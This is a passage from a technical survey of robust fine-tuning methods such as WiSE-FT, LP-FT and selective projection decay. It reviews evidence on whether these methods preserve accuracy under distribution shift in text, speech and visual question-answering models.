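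These rises probably exaggerate the barriers. Wang describes interpolating the transformer blocks, the repeated layers that make up most of the network, and apparently kept the specialised model's input and output layers throughout. The far end of the path would then be a hybrid rather than the base model, whose total loss on ordinary text should be only a few units. The results are a reason for caution about heavy retraining, but they don't show how high the barrier would be on a true WiSE-FT line.

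Flat regions around the pretrained weights may partly explain the smooth paths. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random changes to a model's weights and tested it on general knowledge, maths, coding and safety. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain size of change and then collapsed. The flat region was larger in bigger models.

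The team also tested the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights, since these aren't random. Moving Qwen2.5-7B toward an official further-trained version, whose data resembled the original training data, preserved abilities about as well as moving it in a random direction. Abilities disappeared sooner in the direction produced by tuning on Alpaca, an instruction dataset with a different distribution. This suggests one way that WiSE-FT could work. If fine-tuning carries a model just past the edge of the flat region for some ability, moving halfway back could restore that ability. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would apply to many language models, including those that don't particularly resemble CLIP.

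Connectivity still depends on the shared pretraining. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) averaged models that had the same architecture but were pretrained separately. The loss barrier was 4.6 for a language model with a billion weights and about 6.5 for image classifiers on ImageNet. Guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of ln(1000), or 6.9, so the averaged classifiers had lost nearly all their ability to classify images.

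Li and Shen then changed each network's weights to align the two networks without changing either one's outputs. This cut the language model's barrier to 0.23, although OLMo-7B's barrier stayed much higher. A developer using WiSE-FT avoids this difficulty by starting from the same pretrained weights. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) makes the same point about models tuned from one checkpoint, but adds that neither their shared history nor their size guarantees that averaging them is safe.

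The absence of a large loss barrier between two models also doesn't guarantee that averaging them helps. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) tested WiSE-FT on a Turkish speech recognition model with five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7. The error rate on the main test rose steadily as the weights moved toward the base model, so the fine-tuned model alone was best. An earlier attempt labeled WiSE-FT had averaged two fine-tuned models without moving back toward the base. The averaged model's error rate was 8.71%, between the two models' 7.95% and 9.18%. This showed no large barrier, but it was slightly worse than their mean of 8.57%.

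### When LP-FT should help

LP-FT trains a single model, so it needs neither a zero-shot classifier nor a low-loss path between two sets of weights. The argument for LP-FT comes from a theorem about why plain fine-tuning fails under shift. Kumar and colleagues proved the theorem for a network with two linear layers, one that turns the input into features and one that turns the features into a prediction, trained on squared error in vanishingly small steps.

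In an invented example of the mechanism, the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, which the pretrained backbone already computes as a feature. The output layer multiplies this feature by v, which should be 1 but starts at 0. In all the training data, x₂ is zero.

Training only the output layer gives v = 1, which is correct for all inputs. Plain fine-tuning changes v and the backbone together, but nothing in the training data changes the backbone's weight on x₂. It ends with the feature 1.27·x₁ + x₂ and v = 0.79. The prediction is still right whenever x₂ is zero, since 1.27 × 0.79 is about 1, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 the model predicts 0.79 instead of 1. LP-FT first sets v to 1, which brings the training error to zero, so the second stage does not change the backbone.

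The general theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The network is linear.
- The pretrained features are close to ones that solve the task on both reference and shifted data.
- The shift is large, in the sense that shifted inputs vary in directions that never occur in the training data.
- The output layer starts far from a good solution, as a random one usually does.

Under these assumptions, plain fine-tuning has some error on shifted data at every point in training, so stopping early can't eliminate it. In the experiments, Kumar's team used shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, but plain fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3% accuracy across their ten shifts, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer.

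The proof that LP-FT fixes the problem is much narrower. It covers only perfect pretrained features, where training the output layer alone already gives zero error. Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on the error when the features are imperfect, so the evidence that LP-FT helps with real backbones comes from experiments.

The theorem describes a linear network, in which features don't change at all in directions missing from the training data. Real backbones aren't linear, and the mechanism is less clear-cut in practice. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on animal photographs moved features by an average of 0.0188 for reference images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Features moved more for the reference images, as predicted, but only by about 13%. With LP-FT, the changes were 0.0011 and 0.0009, so much of its benefit may come from changing the features less overall.

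The assumption of good features can fail, as the test with an older MoCo model suggested. As the features get worse, the theorem's lower bound on error shrinks and eventually becomes uninformative. The assumption of a large shift fails for near-copies of the reference data such as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, where plain fine-tuning beat training only the output layer.

The starting output layer matters most when extending LP-FT to other kinds of model. If a developer builds CLIP's output layer from class names, or tunes a language model to write its answers, the layer already works to some extent, so the theorem gives less reason to expect a gain from LP-FT. A new classifier or reward model starts with a random output layer, which is the case the theorem covers. The theoretical argument for LP-FT is therefore strongest in many of the settings where WiSE-FT has no pretrained model to average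 with.

LP-FT may also make the resulting models easier to average. When Juneja's team used it on BERT, the convexity gaps on MNLI shrank and the models no longer split clearly into two groups. Training the output layer alone is a convex problem, so every run should begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same point. But the models also end up more alike, so a soup gains less from combining them.

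## Surveys of many fine-tuned language models

In image models, accuracy on reference data usually predicts accuracy on shifted data. Zero-shot models such as CLIP do better on shifted data than this trend predicts, but fine-tuning removes much of that advantage, which is the motivation for robust fine-tuning. Several surveys of language models show how far these findings hold for text. They compare many backbones and ordinary ways of adapting them, but they don't test methods for preserving robustness, such as WiSE-FT.

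### Question answering

The results most like those on ImageNet come from question answering. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, evaluated more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. Their reference dataset was SQuAD, where a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question about it. The 15 shifted datasets mostly draw on other sources, including news articles, Amazon reviews, film plots, medical articles and English exams from China. The main ways of adapting a model were:

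- Zero-shot use, where the model sees only the passage and the question.
- In-context learning, where the prompt also contains one or four solved examples but the weights stay the same.
- Prompt fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the answer with its existing output layer.
- Span fine-tuning, which adds a new output layer that marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage.

Models span fine-tuned on all of SQuAD fell close to a single trend line regardless of architecture, and larger models were not clearly more robust. Zero-shot and in-context models lay well above the line. Models prompt fine-tuned on a few examples kept part of this advantage, but those span fine-tuned on a few examples kept none. As the number of training examples for GPT models increased from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell, much as it had in Andreassen's image experiments.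 Training only a small share of the weights, for example with LoRA, made no noticeable difference.

Higher effective robustness did not mean higher scores on shifted data. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two did about equally well on the shifted datasets, whereas fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowered its average accuracy on the shifted datasets. But the two question-answering models had different backbones, so comparing them can't show how fine-tuning affected either one.

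The gap between prompt and span fine-tuning fits Kumar's explanation of why fine-tuning does damage, since only span fine-tuning starts with a random output layer. Model size may confound the comparison, though, because the most robust prompt-tuned models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, were also larger than any other model the team tuned on few examples.

Differences in model size may also have distorted comparisons between fine-tuning and in-context learning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that earlier studies used models of different sizes for the two methods. They used the same models and the same number of examples for both, and found that fine-tuned models can generalise well to challenging test sets. They used prompt fine-tuning, so their result doesn't conflict with the weaker robustness that Awadalla's team found with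 a new output layer.

### Does fine-tuning lower accuracy on shifted text?

The BOSS benchmark allows a comparison on a single backbone. Yuan, Chen and colleagues built it for *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023) because they thought the shifts in earlier text studies were often too easy. They assembled 20 datasets for five tasks, with one reference and three shifted datasets per task, and chose shifts that were clearly distinct and challenging. The reference dataset for sentiment analysis, for example, consists of Amazon reviews.

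The table shows their average scores over the three shifted datasets for each task. T5-3B is a Google language model with three billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much stronger OpenAI model from 2023.

| Task | T5-3B, zero-shot | T5-3B, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 35.2 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 53.6 | 64.8 | 68.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 39.0 | 51.9 | 48.9 |
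| Finding names of people, places and so on | 0.0 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| Question answering | 17.9 | 52.9 | 54.2 |

Fine-tuning raised T5-3B's score on 13 of the 15 shifted datasets. The larger of the two drops was on AdvCivil, a set of altered toxic comments, where the zero-shot model scored 75.9. But the zero-shot model scored only 21.0 on the ordinary comments in the reference set, so it was probably labeling almost everything toxic. As with CLIP on iWildCam, fine-tuning T5-3B added far more accuracy under shift than it removed.

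GPT-3.5 Turbo had more ability to lose through fine-tuning, since without any task training it beat the fine-tuned T5-3B on three of the five tasks, most clearly on sentiment. Yuan and colleagues did not fine-tune it, so their results don't show whether tuning would have damaged it the way ImageNet tuning damages CLIP. They also warn that they could not tell which datasets were new to the large models, whose pretraining data may have included the test questions. Current language models are much better without fine-tuning than T5-3B was, so this kind of damage could be more common now than these surveys suggest.

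### Where the trend breaks down

Measuring effective robustness requires a clear trend between reference and shifted accuracy, which text models often show. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 21 models, 19 of them fine-tuned, on eight language tasks with 15 shifted datasets. Scores fell by an average of 20% relative to the reference data, and the best model's score fell by 16%, from 89.2 to 74.6. The scores of people given the same instructions and a few reference examples fell by about 8%, from 87.1 to 80.1, so the difficulty of the shifted questions explains only part of the models' drop.

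On most tasks, shifted scores rose roughly linearly with reference scores. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, the relationship was inverse. T5-small, with 60 million weights, scored 71.6 on MRPC's shifted tests, while RoBERTa-large, with 355 million, scored 65.2. Averaged over all eight tasks, RoBERTa-large was ahead by 6 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that small test samples may explain the inverse relationship.

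BOSS has more exceptions. Its pairs of reference and shifted datasets mostly followed one of three patterns:

- On some, shifted scores rose in a straight line with reference scores.
- On others, they rose slowly up to a turning point and then quickly.
- On most pairs from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they fell and then rose, forming a V.

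Yuan and colleagues suggest that the V appears because moderately capable models improve at a shortcut, such as matching words between the sentences, while stronger models learn the real task. AdvCivil fits none of the three patterns, because models that were better at classifying ordinary comments were consistently worse on the altered ones. The alterations are adversarial, so they may remove the cues that raised reference accuracy.

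Awadalla's team also found a trend that bends. On DROP, a set of questions that often require arithmetic, scores improved quickly only after a model passed about 70 on SQuAD. A straight line gives wrong predictions for such a trend, and a method can appear to add robustness just by moving a model past the turning point. On SearchQA, which uses questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, most zero-shot and in-context models had no extra robustness.

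Image data has such exceptions too. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found precise linear trends across many kinds of image model, but on some shifts the trend held for only some models or for none. A text study should therefore plot its own trend before reporting effective robustness, but most robust fine-tuning papers test too few models to do so.

### The same change helps one task and not another

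Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested whether a model that needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given reference accuracy is also more robust. They fine-tuned each model on training sets of many sizes and interpolated between the results to compare shifted accuracy at equal reference accuracy. They then changed one thing at a time, using 14 datasets from three tasks, and the table gives the effect of each change on average robustness.

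| Change | Natural language inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt fine-tuning in place of a new output layer | Better with few examples | Better with few examples | Not tested |
| Larger BERT model | Little change | Better | Little change |
| More pretraining text (10 million to 1 billion tokens) | Better | Better | Little change |

All three changes reduced the number of examples a model needed, but none improved robustness on every task. The advantage of prompt fine-tuning disappeared at about 1,000 training examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. Kumar's explanation doesn't easily account for this, because more data of the same kind wouldn't supply the variation that the training set lacks, though real datasets may become more varied as they grow.

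Liu's results also limit how far question-answering findings about zero-shot models can be generalized. On natural language inference and sentiment analysis, zero-shot models were no more robust than prompt fine-tuned models with the same reference accuracy, even though the zero-shot models used no reference examples.

Results on some individual test sets differed from the averages. Larger models were more robust on sentiment overall, but they were less robust when trained on single sentences from SST-2 and tested on whole reviews from IMDb. Extra size did not help them handle the longer texts. In question answering, more pretraining text made no difference on average but did help on medical questions.

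Some popular tests leave little room to show an improvement, because some fine-tuned models already lose almost no accuracy on them. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from recent papers and fine-tuned 19 models on them. On 14 pairs with a shifted test set, at least one model scored above 90% on reference data and lost no more than three points under the shift. But on PAWS-QQP, the set of reordered questions that Juneja's team used, the best of the models that were accurate on reference data scored only 50.9%.

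### Does robustness on one test set carry over to others?

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, and three sizes of OLMo2, a newer family from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model learned natural language inference from at most 128 examples of either MNLI or SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions. The team used LoRA and had the models answer "Yes" or "No" with their existing output layer. They then tested each model on the other dataset and six more. They removed all pairs labelled neutral, so guessing would score 50% on every dataset.

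The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after tuning on SNLI, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | Content | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (reference) | Image captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | General sentence pairs | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | Misleading word overlap | 58.8 | 66.7 |
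| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | Similar wording, often with different meaning | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT-30B looks robust on MNLI, where it scores 86.0%, but it does no better than guessing on PAWS. Which model looks better also depends on the test. OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS.

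These differences could still hide a consistent pattern. As a model learns the task, its scores on most test sets should rise together, and this alone would make them correlate. Boglioni's team therefore used a three-step calculation to test whether doing unusually well on one test goes with doing unusually well on another after controlling for reference accuracy.

First, they save the model at many points t during fine-tuning and measure its reference accuracy sₜ and its accuracy sₜᵈ on each shifted test d. Second, for each test they fit a curve fᵈ that predicts shifted accuracy from reference accuracy, and record how far the model lands above or below it:

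eₜᵈ = sₜᵈ − fᵈ(sₜ)

This residual is much like effective robustness, except that the trend comes from checkpoints of one model instead of many separate models. Third, they correlate the residuals of two tests across checkpoints:

ρ = corr(eᵈ¹, eᵈ²)

The result is called a partial correlation. An invented example with four checkpoints shows how much it can differ from an ordinary correlation. The example uses the same fitted curve for both tests.

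| Reference accuracy | Predicted on A and B | Test A | Test B | Residual A | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 56 | 54 | +1 | −1 |
| 70 | 60 | 59 | 61 | −1 | +1 |
| 80 | 65 | 64 | 66 | −1 | +1 |
| 90 | 70 | 71 | 69 | +1 | −1 |

The raw scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.94 because both rise with reference accuracy. The partial correlation is −1, since every checkpoint that does better than expected on A does worse than expected on B.

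With the real models, Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. Two test sets could have a strongly positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models and no more consistent after tuning on MNLI than on SNLI. Whether two tests agree therefore seems to depend on the model and the training data as well as on the tests.

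A paper might, for example, report that a new fine-tuning method raises accuracy on HANS without changing accuracy on MNLI. The model would then cope better with misleading word overlap, but this gives little reason to expect a gain on PAWS or ANLI, where the method might lower accuracy. A developer who chooses a checkpoint or learning rate using one shifted test set has the same problem. Reporting scores separately on several test sets would give a much better idea of what a method does, while an average over them could hide a large loss on one.

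The evidence is limited to one task, and training on 128 examples or fewer is unstable. For instance, OLMo2-13B did worse than the 7B model on SNLI, and accuracy varied widely between runs for some models. Boglioni's team could not establish whether the pretraining data included the test sets, though their checks suggested no outright memorization. Some of the disagreement may also be noise. OPT's accuracy on PAWS stays near 50%, so its residuals there are mostly random and can't correlate reliably with anything. The study also compares checkpoints from ordinary fine-tuning, and a preservation method might produce more consistent improvements across tests.

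WiSE-FT improved accuracy on all five ImageNet variants with the largest CLIP model, and ImageNet accuracy changed too little to explain the shared gain. Accuracy on the variants also correlates with accuracy on ImageNet itself, to differing degrees. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 for ImageNet-V2, but only about 0.6 for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. These are ordinary correlations, so they aren't directly comparable with Boglioni's.

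Taori and colleagues made a closer comparison by correlating models' effective robustness on different image shifts. Effective robustness on synthetic shifts had correlations of only 0.30 and 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Results for image models can therefore differ across tests, much as they do for language models, when the shifts differ enough in kind. Because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap, a gain on all five variants is weaker evidence than a gain on five unrelated shifts.

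## The same methods tried on language, speech and visual question answering

Researchers have tried versions of all the main image methods on models that write text, transcribe speech or answer questions about pictures. Penalties on distance from the pretrained weights have transferred best so far. Averaging with the pretrained model, which worked well for CLIP, did not help in the speech and visual question answering tests below, but neither test was well suited to it. Several reported successes concern something other than distribution shift, such as accuracy on the reference data or the variety of a model's answers.

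### Early work on text

Mixing pretrained and fine-tuned weights was tried on language models before image models. *Mixout* (2020) introduced a method that randomly swaps weights back to their pretrained values, with the aim of stopping large language models from performing badly when they had few training examples. It measured success by accuracy on the task itself, so its results aren't evidence about distribution shift.

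In *Ensembles and Cocktails*, Hewitt and colleagues (2021) studied distribution shift in text generation. Lightweight fine-tuning, which freezes all or most of the pretrained weights and trains a small number of added parameters, did better on shifted data than full fine-tuning but could do worse on reference data. An ensemble of one model tuned each way matched the better of the two on both kinds of data.

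Running two models takes more computation, so the team also proposed "cocktail" fine-tuning, which trains all the weights of one model while also training it to match the outputs of a lightly tuned model. This gave similar improvements. Their theory, for a simple classifier with many classes, describes how training one model to match another's outputs on reference data alone can also transfer the other model's behaviour under shift.

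This is an early sign that combining a cautious model with a specialised one can work for text. However, the cautious model had already learned the task, unlike the one in WiSE-FT. The ensemble also only matched its better member, while WiSE-FT with CLIP beat both parent models. The trade-off may not hold for every language task, since Awadalla's team found no noticeable difference in robustness between LoRA and full fine-tuning in question answering.

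In a short test on text classification, "Model soups" (2022) fine-tuned BERT and T5 many times on four standard tasks and averaged the weights of the best runs into a "greedy soup". The soup often beat the best single model, but by less than on images. The test data came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, so the results show only that averaging text classifiers can preserve accuracy on that distribution. The loss barriers that Juneja's team found between BERT models may partly explain the smaller gains.

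### LP-FT on a text classifier

LP-FT needs no zero-shot model, so it is easier to apply to language models. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) tests it on RoBERTa and offers a new explanation of how it protects the backbone's features. Kumar's team had stressed that the output layer starts fine-tuning close to a good solution, and Tomihari and Sato add that it also starts with much larger weights.

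A model with one feature φ, one output weight v and output v·φ shows why this matters. If the error on an example is δ and the learning rate is η, a training step changes the feature by ηvδ, which changes the output by v times as much, or ηv²δ. If only the backbone changes, the feature must move by 1/v to raise the output by 1. That is 1 when v = 1 but only 0.01 when v = 100. A model with large output weights can therefore fit the new task with small changes to its features.

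Output weights grow during the first stage of LP-FT because the usual training loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in correct answers. With the backbone frozen, only changes to the output layer can increase that confidence. On a set of Amazon reviews, the norm of the output weights was 0.95 after plain fine-tuning and 120 after training the output layer alone. Plain fine-tuning moved the features by 19.4, while LP-FT moved them by 2.3.

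Tomihari and Sato also changed the size of the output weights directly, multiplying them by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning the whole network. Larger weights almost always led to smaller feature changes. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because they changed only the proposed cause. Large weights also make a model overconfident, but dividing its outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data corrects most of this.

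Protecting features is useful only if it improves accuracy under shift. This was tested by tuning RoBERTa on 3,000 Amazon reviews and measuring its accuracy on the three shifted sentiment datasets from BOSS. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Method | Amazon (reference) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 | Average of the three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
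| Plain fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 58.3 |
| Output layer, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 | 54.8 |

Tomihari and Sato conclude that LP-FT is more robust than plain fine-tuning, but the evidence is weak. LP-FT scores 0.7 points higher on average and slightly lower on SemEval, and none of the three differences is much larger than the typical variation between runs. Kumar's team had found an average gain of 9.6 points on images. Training the output layer before LoRA lowered the average score on the shifted data by 3.5 points.

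LP-FT cut the movement of RoBERTa's features by almost nine-tenths on the Amazon reviews but had little effect on robustness, apparently because the pretrained features don't separate positive from negative reviews well enough to be worth preserving in full. Training only the output layer, which keeps those features fixed, was about 6.5 points worse than plain fine-tuning here, although it was 6.9 points better on shifted data in Kumar's image tests. Kumar's theorem assumes good features, so it doesn't predict a benefit in this case.

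LP-FT did somewhat better on reference data, where it beat plain fine-tuning on five of eight GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, tied on one and lost on two. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came on a task with only 225 training examples. A developer with little data may therefore want to use LP-FT, whether or not it improves performance under distribution shift.

### Averaging to keep answers varied

The clearest success for the WiSE-FT formula in language came when Dang and colleagues averaged early and late checkpoints to raise Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Pass@k matters when a user can easily check answers, or can sample many and take the most common one.

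If a model solves a given problem with probability ρ on each attempt, then for that problem

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

The score for a whole test set depends on how the errors are spread across problems as well as on the average error. For two attempts the relationship is exact:

Pass@2 = 1 − (mean error)² − (variance of the error across problems)

In an invented example, an early checkpoint has a mean error of 0.40 and a variance of 0.04, which gives a Pass@1 of 60% and a Pass@2 of 80%. After more training, the mean error falls to 0.35 but the variance rises to 0.12, because the model now solves some problems every time and others almost never. Pass@1 rises to 65%, but Pass@2 falls to about 76%.

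Dang's team saw this pattern when they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for ten passes over 30,000 reworded maths problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. As training went on, the model gave fewer distinct answers and increasingly followed a single line of reasoning.

Averaging the two checkpoints equally restored almost all of the lost Pass@k and also improved Pass@1. Choosing words more randomly reduced the variance of the model's errors but raised their average, whereas weight averaging reduced both. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the averaged model did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint when the team sampled many answers and selected one. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

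These gains are in the variety of reasoning on familiar problems, and the other model in the average was already fine-tuned, so they don't show that averaging preserves robustness to shift. Varied reasoning might also help under shift, because a model with several approaches has more chances to find one that still works, but that has to be tested separately.

Dang and colleagues ran one experiment they call out-of-distribution. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 maths, science and coding questions, then tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Averaging the final checkpoint with one from the third of five training passes improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k. But the training data already included maths, and the AIME has only 30 problems a year.

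### Speech recognition

In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, for Turkish and found that its error rate rose steadily as its weights moved back toward the original ones. Whisper otherwise looks like a good candidate for WiSE-FT because it can transcribe many languages without further training and keeps its output layer during fine-tuning.

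That result is weaker evidence against averaging than it appears, because the test recordings came from the same collection of YouTube speech as part of the training data. On this reference test, the original model got 20.3% of words wrong and the fine-tuned model 17.1%, so it isn't surprising that moving back toward the original raised the error. But when Wortsman and colleagues averaged the zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models at α = 0.5, accuracy on ImageNet also rose slightly, although the zero-shot model was almost ten points behind.

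A fairer test of shift is FLEURS-TR, a set of Turkish sentences read aloud, which Gündüz kept out of the training data. There the original model's error rate was 8.26%, the fine-tuned model's was 8.34%, and the best WiSE-FT average, at α = 0.7, scored 8.32%. Fine-tuning had cost only 0.08 points, so averaging had almost nothing to recover. With CLIP, by contrast, fine-tuning had cost 4.8 points across the ImageNet variants. (A separate part of FLEURS-TR helped decide when to stop training, which may have favoured the fine-tuned model.)

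Averaging three checkpoints from the same run worked slightly better, scoring 8.16% on FLEURS-TR and 17.0% on the YouTube recordings. The average roughly matched or beat the single best checkpoint on every test, but its lead over the original Whisper on FLEURS-TR was too small to distinguish from chance. As in Dang's experiments, the useful models to average with were other fine-tuned checkpoints. All the Turkish averaging results come from one main training run.

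An earlier model in the same study had lost much more accuracy that WiSE-FT might have recovered. Gündüz had fine-tuned a smaller version of Whisper on 997 hours of Turkish, much of it from podcasts. The model ranked first on a public leaderboard for media speech, where tuning cut the error rate from 12.2% to 9.0%. But when another team tested it on FLEURS-TR sentences under 20 combinations of noise and audio compression, its error rate was 13.5%, against 10.9% for the model before tuning. The comparison averaged this model only with another fine-tuned one, not with the original, and the averaged model recovered little of the loss, with an error rate of 13.1%.

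These results also show why α can be hard to choose. Developers usually choose settings on held-out data from the same sources as their training data, and Gündüz's later model scored best on such data without averaging. On a similar small test, another of the fine-tuned models beat the original Whisper, even though the 20-condition test showed that it had become less robust. The choice was easier with CLIP, because a wide range of α improved accuracy both on data like the training data and on shifted data.

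Gündüz then asked whether the damage depends on the backbone. He tuned Whisper and MMS, a speech model from Meta, on the same 12.5 hours of Kazakh recordings from volunteers. He used LoRA for both and trained a similar share of each model's weights. The table shows the change in error rate, in percentage points, on five other kinds of speech. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Speech in the test | Whisper | MMS |
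|---|---|---|
| Parliament | −10.0 | −3.5 |
| TV news | +1.8 | −4.4 |
| Radio | +3.6 | −3.4 |
| Talk shows | +6.6 | −1.5 |
| Podcasts | +6.7 | −2.9 |
| All five | +2.2 | −3.5 |

Fine-tuning made Whisper worse on every test set except formal, prepared parliamentary speech, while MMS improved on all five. The overall direction was the same in all three runs of each model. A method that protects pretrained robustness could therefore help Whisper but may have no loss to prevent in MMS, even with the same training data.

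Gündüz suspects the cause is Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the transcript. The decoder predicts each piece of text partly from what it has already written, so it can adapt to the style of the training text as well as the sound. MMS has no such component. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, and nobody has yet tested the decoder separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

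In speech, averaging may be more promising as a way to retain the original model's abilities. Gündüz cites earlier work in which tuning Whisper on 12 hours of Irish raised its error rate on English audiobooks from 3.7% to 8.8%. This large loss on a task the original model does very well is closer to the situation where averaging helped CLIP.

### Penalties that apply only when needed

The strength of a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights is hard to set, because a strong penalty stops the model from learning the task and a weak one protects little. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) proposes selective projection decay (SPD), which applies the penalty to only some layers.

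At each training step t, SPD computes for every layer

cₜ = −gₜ · (θₜ₋₁ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the layer's pretrained weights, θₜ₋₁ is its current weights, and gₜ is the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. If cₜ is positive, moving further from the pretrained weights would reduce the loss, so SPD does not pull the layer back. If cₜ is negative, moving back toward the pretrained weights would reduce the loss, so SPD pulls the layer toward them.

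The size of the pull depends on how much further the latest step took the layer. If γₜ₋₁ and γₜ are its distances from the pretrained weights before and after the step, then

rₜ = max(0, γₜ − γₜ₋₁)/γₜ

and SPD removes a fraction λ·rₜ of the layer's total displacement. Suppose that a step increases the distance from 4 to 5. Then rₜ is 0.2. With λ = 1, SPD removes a fifth of the displacement and returns the layer to a distance of 4. With λ = 2 it pulls the layer in to 3. A developer can therefore set λ without knowing in advance how far the weights should move.

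LoRA keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only what it adds to them, so SPD pulls those additions toward zero. Tian and colleagues report that this consistently improved LoRA and similar methods on eight commonsense reasoning tasks with LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion weights. They present this as a gain in task performance, while their detailed study of distribution shift covers image classification and segmentation.

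*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a related method, DiGraP, and tests it on shifted text. When used to tune the language model T5 on Amazon reviews, DiGraP scored 85.6% on the reference data and averaged 53.5% on the three BOSS sentiment sets that Tomihari and Sato used. That average is below every RoBERTa result in their table except training the output layer alone, but we can't rank the methods by these scores because the backbones differ. The paper also reports that DiGraP beat the other methods on visual question answering on reference data and under smaller shifts, and was competitive under larger ones.

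### Visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question such as "What color is the cat?" and writes a short answer. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) compared several robust fine-tuning methods on this task using a single backbone. This comparison is the most direct test of whether the image results also hold for a model that writes its answers.

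The researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a Google model that combines an image network with a language model, on about 444,000 questions from the VQAv2 dataset. They then tested it on nine other datasets. Six are "near" shifts, which include edited images, rephrased questions and questions people wrote to fool a model. The three "far" shifts require the model to read text in pictures, interpret poor-quality photographs or use outside knowledge. Every fine-tuned model in the table used LoRA. FTP is an earlier method that learns a limit for how far each layer's weights can move from their pretrained values.

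| Method | VQAv2 (reference) | Near shifts | Far shifts | All nine shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 | 62.6 |
| Output layer only | 78.2 | 67.4 | 30.2 | 55.0 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 73.4 | 31.2 | 59.3 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 | 53.5 |
| FTP | 81.8 | 72.3 | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| SPD | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.9 | 63.6 |

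Plain fine-tuning improved accuracy on all nine shifted sets, by an average of 25 points, so the problem WiSE-FT was designed to solve did not arise. Huang and colleagues suggest that PaliGemma stays robust because it keeps the same structure and training objective during fine-tuning, whereas CLIP's text network is usually replaced with a new classifier. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the objective.

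The near shifts are also rather mild, so the far shifts are the better test. Most of the near sets derive from VQAv2, and the fine-tuned model scored 86.2 on VQA-CP, which has a different pattern of answers, and 86.3 on VQAv2 itself.

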